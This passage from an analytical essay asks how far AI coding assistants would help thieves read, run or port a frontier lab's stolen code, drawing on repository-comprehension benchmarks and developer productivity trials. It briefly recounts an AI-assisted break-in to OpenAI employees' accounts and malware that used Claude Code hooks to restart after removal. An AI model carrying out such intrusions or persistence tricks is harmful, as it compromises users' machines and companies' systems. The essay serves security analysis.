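None of the accounts of these three cases mentions anyone using an AI assistant to read, run or port the stolen material. There seems to be no documented example elsewhere, though some cases come close.

In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the large shared repository where it kept most of its code. The researchers told OpenAI, which thanked them. According to a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, the repository's density may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now sift through it. This is the central claim about assistants and theft, but the story describes no test of it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in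 separate repositories with strict access controls.

The same story describes Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom US prosecutors charged in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to a court filing, he used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. This alleged use did not involve understanding code.

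In the Mistral case, TeamPCP's malware hid in the settings of Claude Code on infected machines, where Claude Code's hooks could restart the malicious code after the user had removed the original package. Nothing in this suggests that TeamPCP asked an assistant to explain Mistral's repositories.

The absence of a documented case would be informative only if such cases usually came to light. If each case had a 2% chance of becoming public (an invented figure), the chance that none of 20 cases had become public would be 0.98 to the power of 20, or about two in three. It would take around 150 cases to bring that chance down to about 5%. So the lack of documented cases is some evidence against widespread and careless use, but almost none against use by a few careful thieves.

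Ding's case suggests that a discreet thief is unlikely to be discovered. Google questioned him on 8 December 2023 about suspicious uploads. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. The company took serious action only at the end of that month, after somebody told it that he had presented on stage in Beijing. A thief who avoided public appearances and asked an AI assistant about the same documents would have given nobody a reason to report him. The best-documented thief is therefore likely to be unusually careless, so his failure is a poor guide to how well others have done.

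Public use is easier to rule out than private use. When Claude Code leaked, analyses and a partial rewrite appeared within a day because the people involved were willing to work publicly. The reports on Mistral's code mention nothing similar. Either few people have the files, or those who do are keeping quiet or found little of interest.

The record also lags behind the technology. Before ChatGPT existed, Ding began copying in May 2022, and the jury reached its verdict three years and eight months later. At that pace, a thief who started in mid-2025, when coding agents were beginning to spread, would face a verdict in early 2029.

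## Tests of whether models understand whole repositories

There is no documented theft to study, so the best evidence on how well assistants read unfamiliar programs comes from researchers who ask models questions about public repositories and grade the answers. This work is mainly relevant to reading the code, the first of a thief's four tasks.

Scores on popular coding benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a model understands a whole repository. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix a reported bug, and the report often contains an error log or a file name that points to the fault. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RepoProbe* that a model can follow such clues and fix the bug without understanding the rest of the program. A thief who wants to learn from stolen code how a rival prepares its training data has no bug report to start from.

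### How SWE-QA works

In *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) assembled 720 questions about 15 Python projects, and several later studies reuse or adapt their test. They began with 77,100 GitHub issues, which are posts where users report faults and ask for help. A language model extracted roughly 127,000 questions about code from the longer posts. Two annotators sorted 1,000 of these by what the asker wanted to know, and another model sorted the rest. About 35% asked how something works, 28% where something is, and 23% why the programmers had done something. The others asked what a piece of code is or what it depends on.

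The researchers used the developers' questions only as patterns. For each project, they chose a function or class and the code around it, and a model wrote a difficult new question based on one of the patterns. Answering one of these questions requires finding where matplotlib, a plotting library, converts data coordinates into display positions for a certain kind of line. A model then drafted a reference answer to each question from code that a search program had retrieved, and experienced developers corrected the draft. Two developers worked on each question independently, and a third joined if they disagreed. The finished answers average 267 words, and a typical question involves about nine functions in three files.

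The model under test gets the question and the repository, but not the reference answer. Peng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREPOQA*, illustrate the search with a question about how Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, implements autodoc, the extension that pulls documentation out of source code. The agent opens one file and finds the classes that do the documenting. It then searches for setup(), the function through which Sphinx extensions start, and finds a line linking a documentation command to the class that carries it out. It reads that class next. Their system keeps several search paths open, scores each step and returns to the most promising one. It beat a simpler agent by up to 7.08 points on SWE-QA, depending on the model.

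Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the models tested, grades each answer against the reference. It awards up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, running in OpenHands, scored highest, with 70.79 out of 100.

GPT-5.1 also scored 61.41 without seeing the repository. It earned 33 of those points for relevance and clarity, which a fluent answer can get even if it is wrong. Access to the code raised its combined marks for correctness, completeness and reasoning from 28 to 38 out of 60. In one answer about Sphinx, GPT-5.1 described the general mechanism well but missed the class and function responsible. Three engineers who graded a set of GPT-5.1's answers scored them higher overall, at 82.33, but still gave them less than 14 out of 20 for correctness.

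The agents had at most ten steps per question. Claude Opus 5 takes several times as many on coding tasks, so a current agent would probably score higher. OpenHands read about 87,000 tokens per question on average, which would cost 26 cents at an assumed price of $3 per million. A thief could ask a thousand questions for a few hundred dollars, but would spend far more finding out which answers were wrong.

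### Harder questions and stricter grading

In *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to remove questions that a model can answer from memory. Claude Code drafted questions about less-studied Python projects, three models answered them without seeing any code, and the researchers dropped the questions that the models answered well. After human checking, 260 questions on 26 projects remained.

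Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 27.69 out of 50 from memory and 40.67 when it could explore the code. Its correctness score rose from 3.34 to 7.34 out of 10. Part of this gap comes from the filter, which kept questions that three models, including Sonnet 4.5, had answered poorly. Still, the agent reached 7.34 with at most 25 turns and a context window of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a large repository.

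RepoProbe has the newest results, from August 2026, and the most demanding grading. Yang and colleagues took their questions from GitHub Discussions, a forum where developers ask about a project, and kept those with an accepted answer. They narrowed 5,233 threads to 500 questions on 50 projects, which average about 380,000 lines of code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each accepted answer into a checklist of one to four facts worth nine points in total, with a tenth point for clarity. Twenty models then answered the questions in Claude Code.

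GPT-5.2 had the best average, 62.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 most often earned every point, on 27.5% of questions. GPT-5.2 earned the clarity point 85% of the time but only 60% of the points for facts, so a reader can't judge the accuracy of its answers by how clearly they are written. The study gives no score for human engineers new to the project, who would also miss things a maintainer knows, so it is hard to say how an assistant compares with the engineers a thief would otherwise hire.

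Yang and colleagues conclude that general progress in AI does not automatically improve models' understanding of repositories. GPT-5.4 scored 60.4%, 2.3 points below GPT-5.2, and MiniMax-M2.5 scored slightly below MiniMax-M2.1. But both declines are small, and GPT-5.2's score varied by 3.8 points when the researchers graded it five times in a separate check. In the other six pairs of older and newer models from the same company, the newer one scored 2.8 to 22.7 points higher. This looks to me like slow and uneven improvement. The newest models in the study date from early 2026.

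Scores also depend heavily on the grading method. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade answers both with the general marks used for SWE-QA and with checklists. On one question, Claude Opus 4.5's score with general marks was 50% in one run and 90% in another, because the judge treated the same claim as an error the first time and a useful addition the second. Checklists roughly halved the spread between runs. GPT-5.2 scored 76.3% with checklists and 91.3% with general marks, so high scores on tests that use general marks are somewhat suspect.

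### How the answers go wrong

Models more often misread code or explain it poorly than fail to find the relevant files. Yang and colleagues had a model sort answers scoring below 60% from three leading systems. On average, the systems found the right code but misread it in 33% of these failures, gave a vague or incomplete explanation in 28%, and missed the relevant files in 19%.

Another 16% were cases of "edit bias", where the model proposes changes to the code instead of working out how it behaves. For example, a user of adk-python, a toolkit for building AI agents, asked for a setting to choose where the program saves its logs, and GPT-5.2 wrote a long plan for adding one. The user wanted the setting only because the program crashed on Windows, where creating a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) can require special privileges. Changing the location would not have stopped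 the crash. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead of linking to it.

How an agent searches a repository also affects its answers. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs on SWE-QA with four models. In one, the agent looks things up in a prebuilt index of the repository. In the other, a main agent sends a second agent to explore the files and receives only a short report. The index design answered 65.2% of questions correctly. The two-agent design answered 46.2% correctly and cost more than twice as much per correct answer.

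About 42% of the failures with the second agent happened when it handed over its findings, and these usually ended in a confident wrong answer. An engineer at the company that owns the code might learn of the mistake from a colleague, but a thief would find out later, perhaps after building on it. A thief may not need an index, since Lyu and colleagues abandoned indexes for their own agent and reported good results, but could lose a good deal of accuracy by choosing the wrong setup for a given model.

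### Condensing a codebase into one file

A thief who wants one feature may prefer working code to an explanation. *Gistify! Codebase-Level Understanding via Runtime Execution* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a similar task. The model receives a repository and one command, such as a single test, and must write one file that gives the same output for that command. The file must work without the rest of the repository and contain only the code that the command needs, taken from the original rather than invented.

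A program can do all the grading by running the file, comparing its output with the original's, and measuring what share of its lines ran and what share match the original code. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in GitHub's Copilot agent, produced a working file for 58.7% of commands when it couldn't run code and 61.3% when it could. About 70% of the lines in its files matched the original, and 80% of them ran. Models did worse on commands that ran through more of the repository.

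Some failures were careless. When Claude Sonnet 4 worked in a different framework, about a third of its failures came from files that still imported the original package, which the instructions had forbidden, and half came from files that crashed or gave different output. In the same framework, OpenAI's GPT-5 mostly failed because it omitted or restructured the test it was supposed to reproduce.

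These were models from 2025. A thief could also retry after a failure, because running the file shows whether it works. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one working file 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). The real figure would be lower, since a model that fails on a long and tangled command will probably fail on it again. To check the file, the thief also needs the original's output, and so must first get that part of the stolen program running, which may be the harder step for training code.

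Lee and colleagues note that anyone can set up the task for a private repository. A company could use it to estimate how easily an outsider with an assistant could extract a particular feature from its code.

### Where, how and why

Questions about a codebase differ in how much they depend on the people who wrote it. An assistant can say where something is by finding the right line. To explain how it works, the assistant has to follow the code, and it can test its explanation if the program runs. The reason somebody built it that way may not be in the repository.

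Gradient clipping limits how far a single training step can change a model's weights. In an invented example, a stolen training codebase sets this limit at 0.3 for the first 5,000 steps and 1.0 after that. An AI assistant can find the setting with one search and explain how clipping works, since the technique is standard, but it can't tell from the code why the limit starts at 0.3. An earlier run may have become unstable without the lower limit, or the lower limit may work around a fault in one generation of chips. Someone may also have copied it from a smaller model without testing it.

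A thief with different chips should keep the setting in the first case and could probably drop it in the other two. An experiment on a small model might not show which case applies, because some instabilities appear only at full scale. The author could explain it in a sentence, as could a comment in the code like the one about failed compression in the leaked Claude Code files.

The models show no particular weakness on "why" questions in these tests. The table gives average scores for six models on SWE-QA and five commercial models on SWE-QA-Pro. All of the models could explore the code.

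| Kind of question | SWE-QA (out of 100) | SWE-QA-Pro (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Where | 66.76 | 39.97 |
| How | 69.13 | 38.08 |
| Why (all) | 69.77 | 36.78 |
| Why: design rationale | 71.48 | 38.46 |
| Why: performance | 67.24 | 35.39 |

On SWE-QA, questions about design rationale had the highest average score of the twelve finer types. Peng and colleagues suggest that models do well when comments or documentation contain the information. Lyu and colleagues' figures don't support their description of design rationale as especially hard. These questions scored slightly above the average for all questions, about 38.1, and the low score for why questions comes mostly from those about performance. Design rationale was again the highest-scoring type among the open-weight models they tested.

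I don't think we can learn much from these scores about reasons that the code's developers never wrote down, because of how the researchers chose their questions. Peng and colleagues discarded any answer that they couldn't support from the code and documentation. Yang and colleagues likewise kept only questions that a reader could answer from the repository and the question itself. Both rules make sense for a fair test, but they remove the questions on which a thief would most need the developers' help.

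Peng and colleagues' reference answers are also reconstructions. The experts who checked them knew the projects well, but the method didn't involve asking whoever wrote the code. One example question is why a method postpones some work until another part of the program needs the result. Programmers often do this to avoid unnecessary work, so a model could guess that reason without reading much of the code. If the programmer had a different reason, the reference and the model's answer could agree and both be wrong.

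RepoProbe's reference answers are closer to the code's authors, since they come from replies that the project's maintainers or the original askers accepted. But Yang and colleagues don't report a separate score for "why" questions. None of these tests measures how often a model recovers a reason that nobody wrote down.

### What models remember of public code

All of these repositories are public, so the models' training data may have included the code and discussions of it. Models would not have this advantage with a stolen private codebase.

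In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They matched 1,318 questions to 134 Java projects and asked two models from 2024 to answer 482 of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 out of 10 on questions posted before its training data ended and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Some answers to the older questions repeated the accepted Stack Overflow answer almost word for word.

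The drop of 14 to 17% is only a rough estimate of how much memory contributed to the models' scores, because later questions may also be harder or concern newer versions of the software. Searching the project's code helped only a little with the later questions, raising Claude's score from 5.44 to 5.68. These models are old and current agents are much better at searching, so the drop may be a different size for current agents.

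Peng and colleagues found a smaller difference. Twelve of their projects come from SWE-bench, which model developers have studied heavily, and scores on these averaged 68.59. Scores on three projects from a newer collection averaged 64.98, perhaps because less of their content had leaked into training data. But scores varied far more among the twelve, from 62.01 for the code checker pylint to 75.42 for the web framework Flask. With only three newer projects, the gap could easily be due to chance.

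The later tests only partly solve the problem. Three of the 26 "long-tail" projects in SWE-QA-Pro also appear in SWE-QA, so SWE-QA-Pro relies mainly on its filter to keep models from answering from memory. RepoProbe uses only projects created since January 2024, but the newest models in the study came out in 2026 and may have trained on many of them. A clean test would use a private repository with the owner's permission, but none of these studies does.

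A model's memory of public code would still help a thief somewhat. A private training codebase probably uses public libraries and published methods, so the model would recognise much of what it reads. This is my inference, and the tests don't measure it. The model would be weakest on whatever is unique to the company, which is also what the thief wants most.

### Size and missing services

A frontier developer's repository may be much larger than the ones in these tests. The projects in SWE-QA average about 230,000 lines, less than half the size of the leaked Claude Code archive. Peng and colleagues argue that larger projects are harder, citing the highest scores on Flask and Requests, which have fewer than 100 files each, and the lowest on pylint, which has over 2,300. But models scored 67.39 on Django, which has more files than pylint, and 71.34 on scikit-learn, which has over 420,000 lines.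 Alebachew and colleagues found only weak correlations between scores and project size, but their models answered from memory, so this doesn't show whether large projects are harder to search.

Within this range, how a project is organised seems to matter at least as much as its size. These results don't show what happens with tens of millions of lines. Larger repositories contain more outdated copies and more functions with similar names, like the half-dozen queue libraries in the account of OpenAI's code, so I would guess that agents make more mistakes in them.

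RepoProbe excluded questions that needed anything beyond the repository and the text of the question, but a stolen codebase might depend on services the thief doesn't have. For example, it might call an internal service that decides which chips a job gets. An assistant could infer some of the service's behaviour from the data that the program sends and expects back, but it couldn't work out how the service chooses between two jobs if that logic is in another repository.

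Models may also understand training code less well than most other code. On SWE-QA-Pro's questions about model training, GPUs and experiment logging, the five commercial models averaged 33.48 out of 50, among the lowest scores of the 48 subject groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, scored 32.56, though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40. This evidence is weak because each group has only four to nine questions, but it concerns the kind of code that a thief of AI secrets would have to read.

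### Code that a model wrote

The tests above assume that people wrote most of the code. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. If this self-reported figure is even roughly right, author-dependence may be falling for reasons unrelated to how well assistants read code.

The argument is that engineers who review code written by a model know it less well than if they had written it. When they need to understand a file, they ask an assistant to read it, and a thief can do the same. If the thief has a comparable assistant, the owner's advantage would shrink. None of the comprehension studies tests this argument, so the rest of this discussion is inference.

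The share of lines a model wrote can differ from the share of decisions it made. If an engineer spends three weeks on experiments and then tells Claude to change the clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3, Claude writes the line, but the engineer knows why it is there. Training code probably contains many such lines, because its settings come from experiments. In ordinary code, such as a tool for displaying logs, the model may have made most of the small choices, and perhaps no person ever knew the reasons for them.

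A model keeps nothing from a coding session unless some program stores it, so a Claude model that wrote a function last month has to read it like any other reader. The reasons for how the code was written may survive in the engineer's instructions, a written plan or the record of the session. Thieves who find such files in the repository could learn more than they would from code written by hand, which often comes with no explanation. If the company stores the files elsewhere, thieves would get only the code.

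Files written by agents can also mislead, as claw-code's progress records did. An owner can ask the people who supervised the work whether such a record is accurate, while a thief has to check it against the code.

Author-dependence could also fall without making the thief's work easier. Suppose the owner's engineers need 10 hours to change a human-written program and a thief needs 40. If a model writes the next version and nobody at the company understands it well, the owner might need 30 hours and the thief still 40. The owner's advantage would drop from 30 hours to 10, but the thief would save no time. In Naur's terms, the program would be partly dead for its owner too. The thief would save time only if model-written code were easier for an outsider to read, perhaps because it is more conventional or has better comments. I know of no evidence on whether it is.

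Researchers could test this directly by giving the same assistant to a project's maintainers and to outsiders, asking both groups the same questions, and seeing whether the gap between the groups is smaller for projects that a model mostly wrote. RepoProbe's 50 projects might be a good starting point, since they all date from 2024 or later and some probably contain a lot of model-written code, though Yang and colleagues didn't report how much.

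## Trials of developers with AI help in familiar and unfamiliar code

An assistant that answers questions about a repository lowers a thief's costs only if it speeds up the thief's engineers, who are new to the code and have no colleague to ask about it. The ideal experiment would time such engineers on a large private codebase with and without an assistant, but nobody seems to have published one. The most careful randomised trial studied experts working on their own projects. Experiments with newcomers have been small and short, and the big studies of 2026 measure developers' output, mostly without recording how well they knew the code.

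### Experts in their own projects

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early trial in which programmers wrote a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types, finished in about 56% less time. The task was to write a new program, so the programmers did not have to understand someone else's code.

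*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal probability. When allowed AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own times.

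Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, an assistant couldn't improve the result just by producing more code. The 246 tasks averaged two hours each, and developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Economists had predicted savings of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The models in that trial are long out of date, but the mismatch between developers' beliefs and their measured speed is still a good reason to distrust their self-reports. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working at three times their former speed. METR's staff gave lower estimates of how much AI had added to the value of their work than any other group in the survey, possibly because they had the earlier mismatch in mind.

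Experts may also be a poor guide to how much AI would help a thief. In the 2025 trial, AI slowed developers more on tasks they had plenty of experience with and on tasks for which they didn't need to look anything up. One developer, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes), thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a test function in the project they hadn't known about. But a maintainer of a very specialised part of a codebase saw no way for an agent to do better than them. The comparisons between tasks split a small sample, so they are only moderate evidence, but Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with a substantial speedup in unfamiliar code.

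An expert already works so fast that an assistant has little time to save. In a hypothetical example, an expert makes a change in one hour and a newcomer takes eight. With an assistant, the expert takes 1.2 hours and the newcomer takes four. A trial of the expert alone would show a 20% slowdown, even though the newcomer's gap with the expert fell from seven hours to 2.8.

The developers also had to satisfy demanding reviewers. METR had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did the core of such tasks correctly but neglected documentation, tests and style. A thief doesn't need the documentation or style, but probably does need the tests.

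In one respect, the trial makes assistants look better than they would for a thief, because the experts could tell when the assistant was wrong. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One explained that a line had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case, and the model didn't have that information. A thief's engineer wouldn't have it either, and might let the assistant delete the line.

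### Why METR changed its design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Developers who ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited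 had trouble saying how long any one task took.

The tasks that developers left out of METR's experiment may resemble a thief's work more than the ones METR measured. This is a guess, because nobody recorded what was left out, but a job that takes 20 hours by hand and two with an assistant is often one in which the person doesn't know the code or the tools. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to account for the missing tasks with assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, and still estimated a speedup of only about 20%.

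METR is now considering shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and tasks chosen by the researchers. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. That would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but it would deter even more of those who refuse to work without AI. For studying stolen code, tasks chosen by the researchers would be the most useful of these changes, because all the developers could start equally unfamiliar with the program.

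### Newcomers on short tasks

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 computer science graduate students about 3,800 lines of an unfamiliar web application for sports statistics. The students had 30 minutes to add a feature without Copilot and then 30 minutes to add a similar feature with it. The first part of the feature took them an average of 21 minutes without Copilot and 10.5 with it. With Copilot, their code also passed more of the 13 automated tests, an average of 7.2 instead of 4.2.

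After each session, the students answered questions about the program, such as what would happen if someone removed a certain block of code. They scored 52% after working without Copilot and 48% after working with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions, and described the work as copying and pasting the first solution Copilot gave.

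All 15 students worked without Copilot first, so they had already spent half an hour in the program when they switched it on. Some of the extra speed is probably due to practice. That practice should also have helped them on the second set of questions, which makes the flat scores more striking. The halved time is a rough indication at best, because the study was small and the program was less than a hundredth the size of the leaked Claude Code.

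Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin ran a cleaner experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time, and gave them 35 minutes to complete two small programming tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write correct solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

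The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Anthropic's summary, that group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without the assistant averaged 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. All 26 people with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result, and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

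Averages hide a lot here, because people used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the participants into six groups:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
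| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so the better scores may come from better programmers. The study also differs in important ways from working with stolen code. Trio is public, with good documentation that GPT-4o had probably seen in training, and the tasks were a tutorial exercise with no old code to work around. A chat assistant from 2024 is also much weaker than a current agent. Shen and Tamkin expect an agent to harm learning more, because the user has less to think about. An agent would presumably save more time as well.

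### Whether a thief needs to understand the code

Both experiments tested what people had learned, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz banned AI. A thief can keep using the assistant and, unlike an employer, may not care whether anyone learns, provided that the system works. For a job with a good correctness check, copying the assistant's output is a sensible strategy, and the four people who did so on the Trio tasks were the fastest group.

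This is a bad strategy when there is no check, as with a porting mistake that only makes the trained model slightly worse. Somebody has to suspect a fault and have some idea where to look, and that skill suffered most in the Trio experiment. An assistant can help with the search, but the participants who relied on one for debugging were the slowest group and had the lowest quiz scores.

Understanding the code matters most to a rival laboratory that wants only one technique from it. On the Trio tasks, the two people who generated code and then asked about it took only four and a half minutes longer than those who only copied, and scored more than twice as high. In the Copilot experiment, the students who understood the program better returned 4.7 times as often as the others to read code they had just written. Engineers working on stolen code could adopt the same habits, but reading a training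 system takes weeks rather than the seconds needed to reread a few functions.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI assistants help newcomers to a codebase more than people who already know it. *LACY* (2026), a paper on guided codebase tours for new employees, cites a study in which experienced contributors using AI gave expert-level insights 70% of the time, compared with 48% for less experienced ones. LACY takes this as a sign that AI helps people more when they already understand the code. But experienced contributors would probably give better answers than less experienced ones without AI too, and the figures don't include either group's results without it. The figures do suggest that newcomers using an assistant still do noticeably worse than insiders using one.

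### Time to a first accepted change

Companies measure how quickly new hires become useful by counting the days until their first pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) report in *EngThrive* that Microsoft aims for a first pull request within seven days and a tenth within the next few weeks. By the tenth, they say, the new hire's pattern of output over the following two years is fairly predictable. The paper draws on Microsoft's own records and surveys and doesn't explain its methods in full, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

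The measure is easy to game. One Microsoft organisation gave new hires trivial changes to submit on their first day. Houck and colleagues think this still helped the new hires, because even correcting a typo requires them to set up the development environment, find their way around the code and learn how the team reviews changes. That may be true at Microsoft, where the environment exists and a colleague can help with it. With stolen code, replacing the missing services could take months, and the measure would miss that work if the first change only corrected a typo.

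An accepted change may not show that anybody understood the code, either. *On Autopilot* (2026) studied pull requests written with AI in open-source projects. Among merged requests from contributors who owned none of the code they changed, about 87% had received no review or comment from anyone else. These contributors' merged requests closed in 0.18 days on average, a little over four hours, compared with about a day for those from the contributors who owned the most code. A newcomer with an assistant can therefore have a change accepted within hours, but the speed may reflect a lack of review more than the newcomer's understanding of the code.

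*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) counts changes merged within seven days and also records whether anyone reversed them within 30 days. A thief has no reviewers, so the nearest equivalent would be how long an outsider takes to run a stolen project's own tests and make a substantial change without breaking them, which none of these studies measures.

### What happened at one company

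He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, report gains they believe are among the largest measured in a real workplace. They studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

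Some of that increase would have happened without AI, or reflects changes across the whole company. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their preferred estimate was 1.46 times as many pull requests with AI. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of which could be zero. The researchers consider the company a favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of the tools.

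People can also inflate a count once it becomes a target, for instance by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues looked for this and found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61. They couldn't measure how much the extra code was worth to customers.

The difference between old and new code matters most for a thief. AI use raised output by about 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the older code is a core Ruby program that dates from 2012. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the cause could be the age of the code or the languages in it. Either way, the result fits the suggestion by Becker and colleagues that old, large projects contain more unwritten knowledge. A frontier AI developer's training code is mostly recent, and OpenAI's main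 language was Python, so assistants would probably help a thief more with that code than with a bank's 20-year-old payment system.

Managers gained about 86%, more than any group of engineers. Many had written little code before, so they are the study's closest group to newcomers. However, they knew the company and could ask their own staff, and the study included only 42 of them.

The gains also grew, from about 1.5 times the earlier output after three months of AI use to nearly twice after nine. A thief's engineers could bring this advantage with them from other work if it comes from learning to use the tools, but they would have to start over if it comes from learning how the tools behave in one codebase. He and colleagues' data can't separate the two explanations. Usage records generally have this problem because, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*,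 they show which tasks people completed but not whether those people became more capable of doing them alone.

Human review didn't keep up with the new code. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers later reversed about the same proportion of changes as before, which is reassuring for the company. But colleagues still reviewed about two in three changes, and a thief's engineers have no colleague who knows the code.

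### Code written and software shipped

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI coding tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (recorded changes to the code). They also worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions for people to use). The number of lines they wrote rose about 17-fold.

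The researchers also checked four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not increased. Public projects and app stores leave out most of the software that companies build for themselves, including training systems.

Their explanation is that each stage of making software combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and that neither can easily replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can stand in for another and zero when it can't at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25. For a single stage in which code *C* and human effort *H* count equally (a simplification of their model, which has several stages), this gives:

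output = (½ × *C*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it to 1.26, and no amount of additional code would raise it further.

Stealing a repository likewise provides a lot of code at once, but it doesn't reduce the human work of testing the code, deciding what to change and judging whether the result is good enough. Assistants help most with writing code, which a thief has already skipped. So the 180% rise in commits is a poor estimate of how much assistants help a thief use stolen code. It is more relevant to a rival that builds its own version, whose engineers have to write all that code.

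The 30% figure isn't a good estimate for a thief either. It is probably too low, because a thief can skip some of the human work behind a release. A laboratory that wants a stolen training system for its own use doesn't need to prepare it for strangers, write release notes or find customers. It can also accept an ugly program that breaks now and then. It still needs somebody to check that the program does what the original did, and the studies of developers don't show how much of the human bottleneck comes from that check.

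The owner's engineers have the same tools. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher, assuming that the new lines are as good as the old ones. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that on a small but growing share of the days people worked on OpenAI's public Codex repository, they made changes that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, so the figures are rough.

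If Kwa is even roughly right, stolen code also loses its value faster, because the copy stays as it was on the day of the theft. Suppose the owner used to need a year to make its own training methods obsolete and now needs six months. A thief who takes four months to get the code working can then use it for two months before it is obsolete, instead of eight. For the thief to gain overall from AI help, it would have to speed up the thief's newcomers more than the people who wrote the code.

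## The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

None of the trials above tested porting, the third of a thief's jobs, but one large port is now well documented. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used coding agents to translate it from Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how he did it, what it cost and which faults got through. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. Sumner therefore works for the company that sells the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and readers have to take his estimate of the savings on trust.

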